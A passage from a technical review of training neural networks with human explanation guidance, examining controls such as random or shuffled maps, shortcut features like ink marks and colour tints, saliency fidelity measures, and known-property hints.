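Shrestha and colleagues also argue that a large drop in training accuracy is a bad sign, because a properly grounded network would do well on both training and test data. This is reasonable when the photograph contains everything needed to answer the question. But when a photograph is ambiguous, the most common answer is often the best guess, so a network that stops relying on answer frequencies must lose some training accuracy. A skin lesion classifier also loses training accuracy when it stops using ink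 marks.

### A method that fails with random guidance

Ying and colleagues designed VISFIS partly in response to these findings. It combines four objectives: answering correctly from the relevant regions alone, being uncertain without them, giving little importance to irrelevant regions, and matching the human map. They created shifted tests from three datasets by grouping questions by their first few words and splitting each group 80/20 between the ordinary and shifted sets, choosing at random which set got the larger share. They chose settings using only accuracy on ordinary data.

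The table gives UpDn's accuracy on the shifted tests. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-generated scenes with exact masks of the relevant objects. GQA contains photographs with annotated objects, and VQA-HAT has maps that people made by sharpening parts of blurred images. The VQA-HAT results exclude yes/no and number questions.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
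| Fresh random regions hidden | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VISFIS, human guidance | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VISFIS, fixed random guidance | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VISFIS beat the unguided network on all three datasets when given real guidance, but did worse than it on all three when the guidance was random. Real guidance also raised VISFIS's accuracy on the ordinary tests by 1.2 to 3.0 points. HINT and SCR showed no clear benefit here, even with real guidance.

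However, the 10.5-point gap between real and random guidance on CLEVR-XAI exaggerates the value of the guidance's content. One of the four objectives trains the network to answer correctly when only the marked regions are visible. If the marks are random, they may exclude the relevant object, and the network can then reduce its loss only by memorising examples or relying on the wording of the question. Fixed random guidance therefore strengthens these shortcuts, which explains why it is worse than no guidance.

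A fairer control hides a new random selection of regions at each step, which requires no human marks. This control scored 39.1%. By this comparison, 4.7 points of the 7.0-point gain on CLEVR-XAI came from the content of the guidance, and the other 2.3 points, about a third, came from hiding parts of the input.

The gains were smaller in other conditions. On three new random splits of CLEVR-XAI, VISFIS improved shifted accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points. For LXMERT, a larger network pretrained on images and text, the gain was 1.1 points, from 73.8% to 74.8%, but random guidance still lowered accuracy to 71.8%. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* found that the advantage of combining the objectives did not always carry over to images with planted shortcuts.

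Ying and colleagues also gave random guidance to one objective at a time and real guidance to the other three. The full method scored 43.8% on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test. Accuracy fell to 36.7% with random marks for answering from the relevant regions, 39.6% for matching the human map and 41.9% for being uncertain without the relevant regions. With random marks in the penalty on irrelevant regions, which is the objective most similar to the original gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, accuracy was slightly higher, at 44.2%. A method can therefore depend on the content of its guidance overall even when one of its objectives does not. The penalty may still need good marks in other settings, because the other three objectives may already have supplied the same information here.

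### When resembling the human map goes with being right

Ying and colleagues then examined how real guidance might raise accuracy. Across their CLEVR-XAI models, the average plausibility of the saliency maps had a correlation of only 0.14 (± 0.19) with accuracy, which gives little support to the natural explanation that guidance helps by making the maps more plausible. The VISFIS network was more accurate than the unguided one, even though its maps agreed less with the human ones (rank correlation 0.23 compared with 0.29).

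The relationship between plausibility and accuracy was much clearer when they also considered fidelity. To measure fidelity, they checked whether the network remained confident when they kept only the regions that a saliency map rated highest, and whether its confidence fell when they removed those regions. They then grouped four million predictions by fidelity and fitted a curve of accuracy against plausibility in each group. When fidelity was high, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible maps to about 90% for the most plausible. Plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy when fidelity was low.

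This makes sense because a map with low fidelity doesn't show what the network depends on, so its resemblance to the human map is largely irrelevant. Ying and colleagues note that the pattern isn't necessarily causal. For example, a question about one large, isolated object may be easier to answer and also produce a cleaner map. Still, the result is a reason to distrust any experiment that reports greater plausibility without checking fidelity.

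Across the CLEVR-XAI models, ordinary accuracy alone predicted shifted accuracy with a correlation of 0.863. Adding measures of whether the networks used the relevant regions correctly did not improve the prediction (0.852), which is discouraging for anyone who cannot run a shifted test.

### Text, and gains that appear only on shifted data

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained language models to classify text while giving more importance to words that people had marked, and tested them on six datasets covering two tasks. This guidance had little effect on ordinary test data but often produced large gains on shifted data.

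The experiments used three kinds of shifted test. The simplest is another dataset for the same task. A *contrast set* contains real examples with small changes in meaning, such as "three dogs" instead of "one dog", and a model passes only if it classifies the original and all its altered versions correctly. *Functional tests* are artificial sentences that check a specific skill, such as handling negation or typing errors. Contrast sets are particularly useful for studying guidance, because a model that ignores the changed word cannot pass when the change alters the correct label.

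In an underspecified problem, we would expect gains to appear only on shifted data, so a study that tests only on ordinary data can easily miss a real effect of guidance. But we can't tell from this pattern whether the guidance helped through its content or through regularisation, since anything that weakens a shortcut will tend to help on shifted data and not on ordinary data.

Joshi and colleagues found that guidance could still help when people had annotated only a few examples, or when it came from a list of important words for the whole task instead of marks on each text. This may be because a little accurate information is enough to help, or because the exact words matter less than the penalty. Comparing such a list with a random list of equally common words, rather than with no guidance, would distinguish these explanations.

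### Could random maps work by smoothing?

In a review of papers on the Alignment Forum, alignment researcher Quintin Pope offered a more specific explanation of why random maps help. He first guessed that networks benefit from depending on only a few parts of their input. His later best guess was that training on random maps has a smoothing effect because it limits the size of the input gradients, so the output changes less when the input changes slightly. He did not test this.

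It is plausible for a penalty on squared gradients, because random marks then shrink all the gradients on average. HINT is less straightforward because its loss compares the order of sensitivities. If the human ranking is replaced by a fresh random one, each pair of regions is in the wrong order half the time, so the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{HINT}}] = \tfrac12 \sum_{\text{pairs } (r,r')} |\alpha_r - \alpha_{r'}| .$$

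A network can reduce this either by making all its sensitivities small or by making them large but equal, and only the first would smooth its response.

A bigger difficulty is that the shortcut in VQA-CPv2 is in the question, while the maps cover the photograph. Making the network less sensitive to the photograph should, if anything, make it more dependent on the question's wording. Smoothing could still help indirectly by changing the later layers that process both, but the conjecture doesn't explain why this would weaken the preference for common answers. The zero-score penalty also produces a similar gain without acting on gradients directly, though it may reduce them by making the network less confident.

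The VISFIS results fit Pope's earlier guess somewhat better. Ying and colleagues scale each saliency map to a fixed length before penalising the importance of irrelevant regions. Shrinking every gradient therefore doesn't lower the penalty, but concentrating importance on a few regions can. This was the only objective that did as well with random marks as with real ones.

An experiment could test the smoothing conjecture by penalising the gradients on all regions equally and comparing the result with that of using random maps. If smoothing is the cause, both methods should reduce the gradients and raise accuracy by similar amounts. Shrestha and colleagues compared accuracies and rankings of regions, but not the sizes of the gradients.

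### Control guidance in recent work

Some newer experiments find that content matters. For *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 20 people as they controlled a robot while looking through its cameras. They then trained a network to operate the robot from images and instructions, with a guidance loss that pulled its attention weights towards the recorded gaze. The average success rate over 18 real tasks rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. The network needed no gaze data after training.

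Pani and colleagues also replaced the recorded gaze with generic attention patterns, and real gaze gave better targets. A generic pattern is a stricter control than random noise because it can contain useful general information, such as the fact that important objects are often near the centre of the picture. The comparison may understate the value of gaze, because some of the "real" guidance was also generic. The system used a central pattern when it couldn't reliably transfer a gaze point from one camera to another.

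Varying the quality of the guidance gives more information than only comparing real guidance with random guidance. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models (2026)*, researchers added noise to the guidance maps or replaced them with better ones. Better maps raised accuracy on shifted data from 39.0% to 45.4% for one photo collection and from 46.6% to 56.8% for another. A general regularising effect could explain these gains only if the better maps also differed in some other way, such as covering a smaller area.

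Gains in plausibility should be tested against control guidance, just as gains in accuracy should. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation (2025)* compared training on human-marked words with a penalty that concentrated the model's attention without using any marks. Both made the attention maps more plausible on all three text datasets without harming classification. People usually mark only a few words, so a map that highlights fewer words may agree with them better even if the model learned nothing from their marks. However, the penalty was very sensitive to its weight, and too high a weight made the maps less plausible again.

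Two other recent studies found the opposite of the HINT and SCR results. The networks followed the guidance, but their accuracy changed little. In *Learning from the Right Regions (2026)*, all four medical imaging networks learned to concentrate their saliency maps on the annotated regions, even with a low guidance weight, but the effect on classification was mixed. *CAMAL (2026)* reports that training attention on object outlines mainly improved the attention and improved task performance more modestly. Random maps would be a weak test of whether content matters in such cases, because there is little gain in accuracy to explain.

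### Controls for a claim of successful guidance

No single control excludes every alternative explanation. The following five change different things.

| Control | How to produce it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Train on the same examples for the same number of steps | Extra training caused the gain |
| Guidance without content | Penalise all gradients equally, or hide fresh random regions | Regularisation caused the gain |
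| Shuffled guidance | Give each image the map of another image | The size, shape or usual position of the marks caused the gain |
| Reversed guidance | Mark the relevant parts as irrelevant and vice versa | The network ignored the marks |
| Graded guidance | Replace a growing share of the marks with wrong ones | The gain doesn't depend on how accurate the marks are |

Shuffled maps are often a more informative control than uniform random scores, which look nothing like a human map. In Waterbirds, for example, many birds are near the middle of the photograph, so the outline from one photograph will often cover part of the bird in another. If shuffled outlines worked as well as correct ones, developers could conclude that a rough central mark was enough and skip tracing each bird.

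The guidance weight $\lambda$ also needs to be tuned separately for each control. A value that works well for accurate marks may be far too high for random ones, and using it for both would make the real guidance look better than it is. For the same reason, a control that harms performance, such as the fixed random marks in VISFIS, should not be the only control. The fairest estimate of the effect of content compares real guidance with the best-performing control that lacks that content.

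Before interpreting equal results, researchers should use a high-fidelity saliency measure to check that the network followed the guidance on new examples. They also need a test that a network cannot pass without the marked evidence, and separate scores for the types of example where guidance should help and those where it should not. Reporting accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data shows whether improving one lowered the other.

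More runs allow the comparison to detect smaller effects. The margin of error for VISFIS on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test was about 1.1 points, which is small enough to establish a content effect of 4.7 points but not one of half a point. A developer who wants to show that human marks are unnecessary should therefore decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable, and do enough runs to rule out a larger one.

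## Can a model match the guidance and still use the wrong evidence?

A network's saliency map can agree perfectly with the rationale while its answers depend on a shortcut. Suppose a skin lesion classifier has learned to use ink marks. Let $s$ be 1 if the photograph contains a mark and 0 if it doesn't, and let the output be

$$f(s) = 3s^2 - 2s^3, \qquad f'(s) = 6s(1-s).$$

This is the cubic function from the two-feature model on a different scale. Changing the mark alone moves the output from 0 to 1, but the derivative is zero at both values of the mark, so a gradient penalty at the training points does not detect the model's dependence on it.

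If we add a very weak dependence on the lesion, the output becomes $f(s) + 0.01b$, where $b$ is 1 for a suspicious lesion and 0 for a harmless one. The gradient is 0 for the mark and 0.01 for the lesion, so 100% of the map lies inside the rationale. Yet adding the mark changes the output by 1, while replacing a harmless lesion with a suspicious one changes it by 0.01.

### Measurements that reveal the dependence

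The gradient misses the shortcut because it describes only tiny changes to $s$. Measurements that change $s$ by a realistic amount can detect the shortcut, but some work only for photographs that contain the mark.

| Measurement of the effect of $s$ | Photograph without the mark | Photograph with the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies (standard deviation 0.15) | −0.135 | −0.135 |
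| Change in output when 0 replaces $s$ | 0 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Change in output when 0.5 replaces $s$ | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Change in output when $s$ switches to its other value | +1 | −1 |

*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along a straight line from a chosen baseline to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two. The average of $6s(1-s)$ between 0 and 1 is 1, so the method attributes the full effect to the mark in a photograph that has it. For a photograph without the mark, the input equals the baseline and the result is zero, although adding a mark would reverse the diagnosis. Replacing $s$ with 0 also gives zero for that photograph. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies gives a nonzero result with the wrong sign, because the function slopes downwards just below 0 and just above 1.

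The most direct test is to switch the shortcut. This requires two versions of the same photograph that differ only in the shortcut, or at least a test set with a shifted distribution.

### Three shortcuts and four measures

The most complete experiment of this kind is in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* by David Dembinsky, Adriano Lucieri and Andreas Dengel. They pasted grey pictures of clothing onto small colour photographs, each at a random position, size and angle. The network has to identify which of ten kinds of clothing is shown, and the item's outline serves as the rationale.

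Three versions of the dataset contain a shortcut. The first has a coloured square in the upper-left corner, similar to the markers in some medical images. In the second, the subject of the background photograph is correlated with the kind of clothing. The third has a colour tint over the whole image, similar to the colour differences between scanners. The shortcut matches the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. It matches in 10% of the shifted test images, which is chance level for ten classes.

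Dembinsky and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50, from scratch. They also used a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet, which divides an image into small tiles and processes them as a sequence. They tested the four VISFIS objectives one at a time. Two edit the input. One hides everything except the clothing, and the other hides the clothing under a circle so that the hole doesn't reveal its shape. The other two are gradient penalties. One penalises the share of the map outside the clothing, and the other penalises the mismatch between the map and the outline.

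The first measure of success was accuracy on the shifted test. The second used two sets of diagnostic images, one showing only the clothing and the other only the shortcut:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{clothing}} - A_{\text{shortcut}},$$

where each $A$ is the accuracy on one set. A network that scores 60% on clothing alone and 90% on the shortcut alone has $\Phi = -30$ points. Both accuracies need reporting, because $\Phi$ can rise when the network merely gets worse at using the shortcut. The third measure was plausibility, as the share of the saliency map inside the outline, for six ways of computing maps. The fourth was fidelity.

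Without guidance, the networks learned the shortcuts, as intended. As the shortcuts became more reliable in training, accuracy rose on ordinary test images and fell on shifted ones.

### Better behaviour and better maps came from different objectives

Training on the clothing alone improved behaviour most clearly. It raised shifted accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average and made the networks rely more on the clothing, especially when the shortcut was the square or a background that matched in 95% of images. The two gradient penalties raised shifted accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average.

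The order was reversed for plausibility. The gradient penalties increased the share of the map inside the clothing by up to 14 points on average, and training on the clothing alone had a smaller effect. Even small values of $\lambda$ shifted the maps, and larger values added little.

The gains in plausibility also depended on how the researchers computed the maps. The gains were similar for the plain gradient, the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients, but weaker and less consistent for three methods that hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. Training had penalised the plain gradient, so the networks improved most on the measurements closest to it. Dembinsky and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

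The accuracy gains are probably too high, because in the main analysis the researchers chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on the shifted test itself. (An appendix describes tuning on validation images instead.) For each objective and dataset, they trained networks with five values of $\lambda$, took the median accuracy over five runs for each value and kept the best. Choosing the best of five noisy results produces a gain even if the objective does nothing. If chance moved each median by about one point, the best of five would on average be 1.2 points too high, which is most of the 1.6 points reported for the gradient penalties. The 4.8-point gain is harder to explain by chance. $\lambda$ was chosen the same way for all four objectives, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the size of any gain.

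### Why a colour tint resists guidance

None of the objectives worked reliably against the tint. A mask can hide the corner square or the background without hiding the clothing, but the tint covers the clothing too. The clothes are grey in the original pictures, so any colour comes from the tint. A network trained on the clothing alone can still use that colour to predict the class.

Hiding the background removes hardly any information about the tint. Suppose each pixel shows the tint plus independent variation with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging $m$ pixels reduces the error to $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, so 100 pixels of a coat give an estimate of the tint with a tenth of the error of a single pixel. A penalty on gradients outside the coat has the same weakness, because the network can satisfy it by estimating the tint from the coat.

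The gradient penalties compared somewhat better here than on the other shortcuts, but mainly because training on the clothing alone had lost its advantage. Randomly changing the tint while keeping the label would address this shortcut directly, but someone would have to know that colour is irrelevant, which an outline of the clothing doesn't show.

### Shifted accuracy can rise while fidelity falls

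When the background matched the class in 95% of training images, training the ResNet18 on the clothing alone raised shifted accuracy and made the network rely more on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six kinds of saliency map. This apparent contradiction comes from what the fidelity score measures.

The score compares two ways of removing pixels. The first removes the pixels that the map rates highest, then the next highest, and so on. The second starts with the lowest. Let $u_i$ be 1 if the network still gives its original answer after $i$ steps of the first procedure, and 0 otherwise, and let $v_i$ be the same for the second. With $n$ steps in all, the score is

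$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3 (v_i - u_i) .$$

A map scores well if removing its brightest pixels changes the answer quickly and removing its darkest pixels does not. The cubed factor makes the early steps count most. The score compares each answer with the network's original answer, so it doesn't depend on whether the original answer is correct or what evidence the network used.

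A map can have excellent fidelity even when the network relies on a shortcut. Suppose a network uses only the corner square, and its map is brightest there. With 20 steps of 5% each, the first step removes the square and changes the answer. If the answer survives the second procedure until every pixel is gone, the score is about 5.5, close to the maximum.

Another network might recognise a coat from its collar, sleeves or hem, and change its answer only when a quarter of the image has been removed. Even if the map ranks the pixels in the best possible order, the first four steps contribute nothing and the score falls to about 2.3. The map is as accurate as before, but the score is lower because this network's answer is harder to change.

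Something similar may have happened in the background experiment. Training on the clothing alone shows the network images with large parts missing, which may train it to give the same answer when the fidelity test removes pixels. The test also used the same neutral fill as the training, but the results were similar when the test added noise instead, so familiarity with the fill can't be the whole explanation.

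Dembinsky and colleagues suggest a different explanation for another case, with the corner square at 95%. Combining all four objectives improved shifted accuracy, reliance on the clothing and plausibility, but reduced fidelity. They argue that guidance moved the maps towards the clothing more than it moved the network's behaviour, so the maps failed to show the network's remaining dependence on the square. Switching the square in images where the map ignores it could distinguish the two explanations. If theirs is right, the network's answer would still often change.

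The transformer started with lower fidelity in several settings, and guidance raised its fidelity more often than the other network's. No objective raised fidelity consistently across both networks, so a change in the score is hard to interpret without knowing how the network behaves when the shortcut changes.

### Earlier evidence from chest X-rays

Earlier work on medical images had also improved networks' behaviour without improving their saliency maps. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) expected networks that generalise well to rely on the same anatomy as a doctor, but found little support for this.

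Two datasets were built from real X-rays. In the first, the task was to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one hospital. In the second, the task was to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the sick patients had X-rays taken from one direction (front to back or back to front). The validation and test sets reversed these correlations. The rationale for the heart task was a large circle that excluded the edges of the image, and the rationale for pneumonia was a set of boxes drawn around the affected areas.

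The table shows the *AUC*, the probability that a network gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. "Overlap" is the area shared by the rationale and an equal number of the brightest pixels in the gradient map, divided by the area they cover together. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
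|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Only images with shuffled pixels outside the rationale | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

ActDiff shows the network each image twice, once with the pixels outside the rationale shuffled, and penalises differences between the network's internal representations of the two versions. GradMask computes the input gradient of the difference between the "sick" and "healthy" scores and penalises it outside the rationale.

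For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell slightly. GradMask had the highest overlap, but its AUC was no better than guessing. On the heart images, GradMask and ActDiff improved both measures, whereas shuffling gave the highest average AUC with slightly less overlap than no guidance. (The results with shuffling varied considerably between runs.)

The pneumonia maps were poor throughout, so these results don't show that a network can use the lungs correctly while its map accurately highlights other areas. An overlap of 0.08 may mean that the map has low fidelity or that the network still uses other parts of the image.

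Viviano and colleagues also made artificial images containing one or two crosses, which the network had to count. During training, a small box in a bottom corner revealed the answer. In this case, networks with better overlap did generalise better. The box had a fixed place outside the rationale, so a mask could exclude it. By contrast, the direction of an X-ray changes the appearance of the lungs, shoulders and torso together, so, like the colour tint, it leaves traces inside the rationale.

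Even with the crosses, a map could be misleading. One network was trained only on shuffled backgrounds, which never showed the box in its usual form, and it learned to count crosses. Its maps still highlighted the box on the complete images, so a developer who judged the network by its maps would have rejected a good model.

Some forms of guidance also reduced performance when the shortcut was absent. In a version of the pneumonia data with no correlation between direction and illness, the AUC was 0.76 without guidance, 0.75 with either of the two gradient penalties, 0.60 with ActDiff and 0.50 with shuffling.

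### Results that favour guidance

Some studies report that saliency maps and behaviour improve together. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* describes EGAT, which combines guidance with *adversarial training*. For each photograph, training searches for the tiny pixel change that disrupts the network most, then penalises the resulting changes in the network's probabilities and Grad-CAM map. A separate guidance loss compares the Grad-CAM map with a guide. The standard guide is a greyscale copy of the photograph, which treats bright pixels as relevant, so in a photograph of a black dog on snow it would favour the snow.

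The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on each of the four VLCS photo collections and tested them on the other three. EGAT was more accurate than ordinary training in 11 of the 12 combinations, and by 4.4 points on average across all 12. It also had the best average rank among six methods, but that ranking is less reliable because the published table seems to contain a copying error. For two of the competing methods, three scores appear twice, identical to the second decimal, with the training and test collections swapped.

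It is unclear how much the guidance loss contributed. The researchers removed it in a separate experiment, but didn't test the resulting networks on the other collections. When an attacker altered images from the same collection, accuracy was higher without the guidance loss in five of eight cases. The loss didn't consistently improve fidelity either. It gave better results in only four of eight cases when the researchers removed the highlighted parts of an image, and in only two of eight when they kept only those parts.

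Accuracy on the other collections rose when human maps replaced the greyscale ones, which is the better evidence for guidance in this study. Good maps therefore probably changed the model's behaviour, at least in combination with adversarial training.

In a second favourable study, with maps based on physics, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained a network to find the tip of a growing crack in an aluminium plate (*Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*). Cameras track how each point on the surface moves under load, and the network receives these movements as an image. An earlier network had concentrated on the crack path behind the tip, where the measurements contain many errors.

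In a standard theory of fracture, the leading term for the stress around the crack tip is proportional to $1/\sqrt{r}$, where $r$ is the distance to the tip. Talies and colleagues fitted this theory to the measured movements, calculated the stress at each point and made two kinds of map. The binary map marked points above a fixed stress as 1 and the rest as 0, while the gradual map's values decreased as the stress decreased. As controls, they used two misleading maps that directed the network to the corners of the image.

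They trained ten networks with each kind of map. The first 30 passes through the data were without guidance, so that each network's own saliency map could become meaningful. The next table shows the averages. *Reliability* is the share of images in which the network marks exactly one connected region, measured here on 102 images from a plate with a different geometry and load. The fidelity score measures how well the network performs as the brightest parts of its map disappear, so lower is better.

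| Guidance map | Validation loss | Reliability on shifted data | Fidelity score before guidance | Fidelity score after guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Binary stress map | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Gradual stress map | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Misleading, one corner | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Misleading, two corners | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

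The binary map improved the fit to the labels, performance on shifted data and fidelity. The misleading maps made fidelity worse, so longer training alone can't explain the improvement. This is probably the clearest case in which guidance improved all three at the same time.

Guidance with the gradual map, which came from the same theory, gave the best fidelity and tied for the lowest validation loss, but reliability was 19 points lower than without guidance and varied widely between runs. Talies and colleagues write that physical guidance in general improves robustness, but their results support this only for the binary map. Reliability is also an indirect measure because the shifted images have no labels, so a network that marked a single region in the wrong place every time would still score 1.

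They kept each network at the point where its validation loss was lowest, so the figures show how good each kind of training can be and may overstate the results of an ordinary run.

### Language models trained to explain themselves

A language model's explanation can be a sentence instead of a saliency map. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations still match a model's behaviour after that behaviour changes. The main model tested was Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

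In one task, a multiple-choice question came with an answer suggested by the user. The researchers recorded the model's answers with and without the suggestion, then trained the model to report whether removing the suggestion would change its answer and, if so, to what. The explanations used for training described the original model and stayed fixed during training. A second loss kept the model's behaviour close to the original, but some of its answers still changed.

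Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour in 79% of cases. The match rate was 82% on a task about judging people's conduct in personal stories and 63% on a task about refusing requests. The model had therefore learned to do more than repeat its training explanations. Its explanations also tracked changes in behaviour caused by further training on other data, without any new explanations to learn from.

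The effect depended on the second loss, which kept behaviour close to the original. Without it, the explanations described the old model better than the new one. Guo and colleagues also copied internal activations from one question to another and measured how much this shifted the answer and the explanation. The correlation between the two shifts was 0.89 with the second loss and 0.53 without it. This suggests that the model trained with the second loss used some of the same internal computation for both the answer and the explanation.

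Explanation and behaviour can thus change together, but in these experiments the explanation followed the behaviour. Saliency guidance is meant to correct the behaviour by changing the explanation. A model that accurately reports following the suggested answer is still using a shortcut. Guo and colleagues trained for fidelity, using explanations of what the model did, whereas a rationale describes what it should do.

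### When a better map means better evidence

The theory behind EGAT helps explain why the studies disagree. Suppose an image consists of an object and a background that don't overlap, and only the object determines the label. Let $\Delta$ be the size of a change to the background, and let $\kappa$ limit how fast the gradient can change from one input to another. Then the output changes by at most

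$$\lVert \nabla_{\text{background}} f(x) \rVert \, \Delta + \frac{\kappa}{2}\Delta^2 .$$

A gradient penalty reduces the first term. In the ink example, that term is already zero, but $\kappa$ is 6 and $\Delta$ is 1, so the output could still change by as much as 3. It actually changes by 1. If the gradient is zero at both ends, the largest possible change is $\kappa/4$, because the slope has to rise from zero and return to it within the same distance. A smooth enough function therefore cannot have zero gradient at both ends and still change by a large amount between them.

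For photographs, the second term can be very large. If 30,000 background pixels each change by 0.3, then $\Delta^2/2$ is 1,350, and $\kappa$ has to be below about 0.0007 to guarantee a change of less than 1. EGAT encourages smoothness by keeping Grad-CAM maps stable under tiny changes to the image. But the theory concerns the input gradient and all the inputs between two backgrounds, so it doesn't guarantee that an EGAT network will ignore a new background.

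Training can also control the gradient over a whole region. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) calculates guaranteed bounds on how much a network's explanations can vary over a set of inputs and uses these bounds in training. In the ink example, a bound covering all values from 0 to 1 would include the gradient of 1.5 at the midpoint, so it would expose the shortcut.

Training on the object alone doesn't rely on the gradient. If a photograph of a suspicious lesion contains ink, hiding the ink changes the output from 1 to 0 while the label stays the same, so the loss becomes large. This is probably why training on the clothing alone worked better than gradient penalties against the corner square and the background. Heo and colleagues give a related result for training with altered inputs. The network's remaining dependence on the shortcut is limited by how far any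 possible value of the shortcut lies from one where the trained network already has a low loss.

We can therefore be optimistic about guidance when the shortcut lies outside the rationale, the rationale contains enough evidence for the answer, and training either covers realistic changes to the shortcut or produces a function smooth enough for gradients to predict the effect of those changes. The stress maps for cracks come close to meeting these conditions, because the unreliable measurements lie mainly along the crack's path and the useful evidence lies around its tip.

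The sceptics are right that a model can match the guidance and still use the wrong evidence when the guidance controls only the saliency map at the training points, or when the shortcut is also visible inside the rationale. The bound above doesn't apply to shortcuts such as a colour tint or the direction an X-ray was taken from, because separating the object from the background no longer separates relevant evidence from irrelevant evidence.

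## Which guidance cannot lead learning away from the target?

A wrong mask can steer a network towards the shortcut. Two older kinds of guidance, true statements about the target function and extra rewards of a particular form, are mathematically guaranteed not to do this. Of the two, only true statements can also resolve an ambiguity.

### Known properties of the target

Abu-Mostafa (1992) developed a systematic method for adding hints to learning from examples. His later review, *Hints* (1995), defines them as properties of the target function that we know independently of the training examples. *Known properties* is a clearer name for them here because they describe the whole function, unlike the opening lines of a solution in a language model's prompt, which relate to only one answer.

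Fyfe (1992), in *Invariance hints and the VC dimension*, gives the example of an odd function, for which $f(-x) = -f(x)$. Suppose the training data contain only two points, $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 1$. The functions $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $|x|$ all fit. If we know that the target is odd, we can rule out $x^2$ and $|x|$, which leaves $x$ and $x^3$.

Abu-Mostafa teaches such properties through *virtual examples*, which need no labels. To teach oddness, the network can be penalised by $[f(x) + f(-x)]^2$ at any input $x$. At $x = 0.5$ this penalty is 0.25 for $x^2$ and zero for $x^3$. If a transformation $g$, such as mirroring a photograph, should leave the answer unchanged, the penalty is $[f(x) - f(g(x))]^2$. In *Monotonicity Hints*, Sill and Abu-Mostafa use the knowledge that an output can only rise (or only fall) as some input rises, and test this approach on two real problems, one of them about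 credit card applications.

Guidance cannot lead learning away from the target if it encodes a property that the target has. Suppose the target $f^*$ fits the training data as well as any model does. Because it has the property, its guidance loss is zero, the lowest possible value, so no other model can have a lower total $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{guide}}$, however large $\lambda$ is. A wrong model that fits the data equally well but lacks the property has a higher total for every $\lambda > 0$. Where a shortcut predicts the labels better than the target does, as with ink marks around skin lesions, $\lambda$ has to be large enough to outweigh that advantage, but the shortcut's guidance loss is still never lower than the target's.

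The argument requires that the network can represent the target and that the virtual examples cover the inputs that matter. *Data augmentation*, which usually means adding mirrored or shifted copies of the training images, covers only inputs close to those images. Leen showed in 1994 that adding transformed inputs is equivalent to adding a penalty much like Abu-Mostafa's. *Generative Hints*, a recent paper on image classifiers, extends the coverage by training a generative model on the images and enforcing the property on the new images it produces. Random noise worked well enough as a source of virtual examples for small tables of data, but it does not resemble photographs.

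A true property of the target doesn't help if the shortcut also satisfies it. Mirroring a photograph changes neither the kind of bird nor the kind of background, so the bird classifier and the background classifier both satisfy the mirror property perfectly. The property "replacing the background does not change the label" would rule out the background classifier, but it is much closer to a description of the shortcut, so a developer who can state it already knows most of what the guidance was supposed to supply.

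### Properties that are only roughly true

If the target slightly violates the property, its guidance loss is a positive number $\delta$. A wrong model with zero guidance loss then has a lower total loss than the target whenever its task loss exceeds the target's by less than $\lambda\delta$. If both fit the labels equally well, minimizing the total loss favours the wrong model for any positive $\lambda$.

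The damage may still be small. Suppose the target is $x + a$, which is nearly odd if $a$ is small, and the network can represent any line $wx + c$. If the training inputs average zero, the squared task loss and the oddness penalty together contain

$$(a - c)^2 + 4\lambda c^2,$$

which is smallest at $c = a/(1+4\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the network learns only a fifth of the constant. But its error is never more than $a$, and it shrinks to nothing as $\lambda$ does. The training data limit the damage here because they contain evidence about $c$. If they contained none, the penalty would set $c$ to zero at every $\lambda > 0$, and the error would be the whole of $a$.

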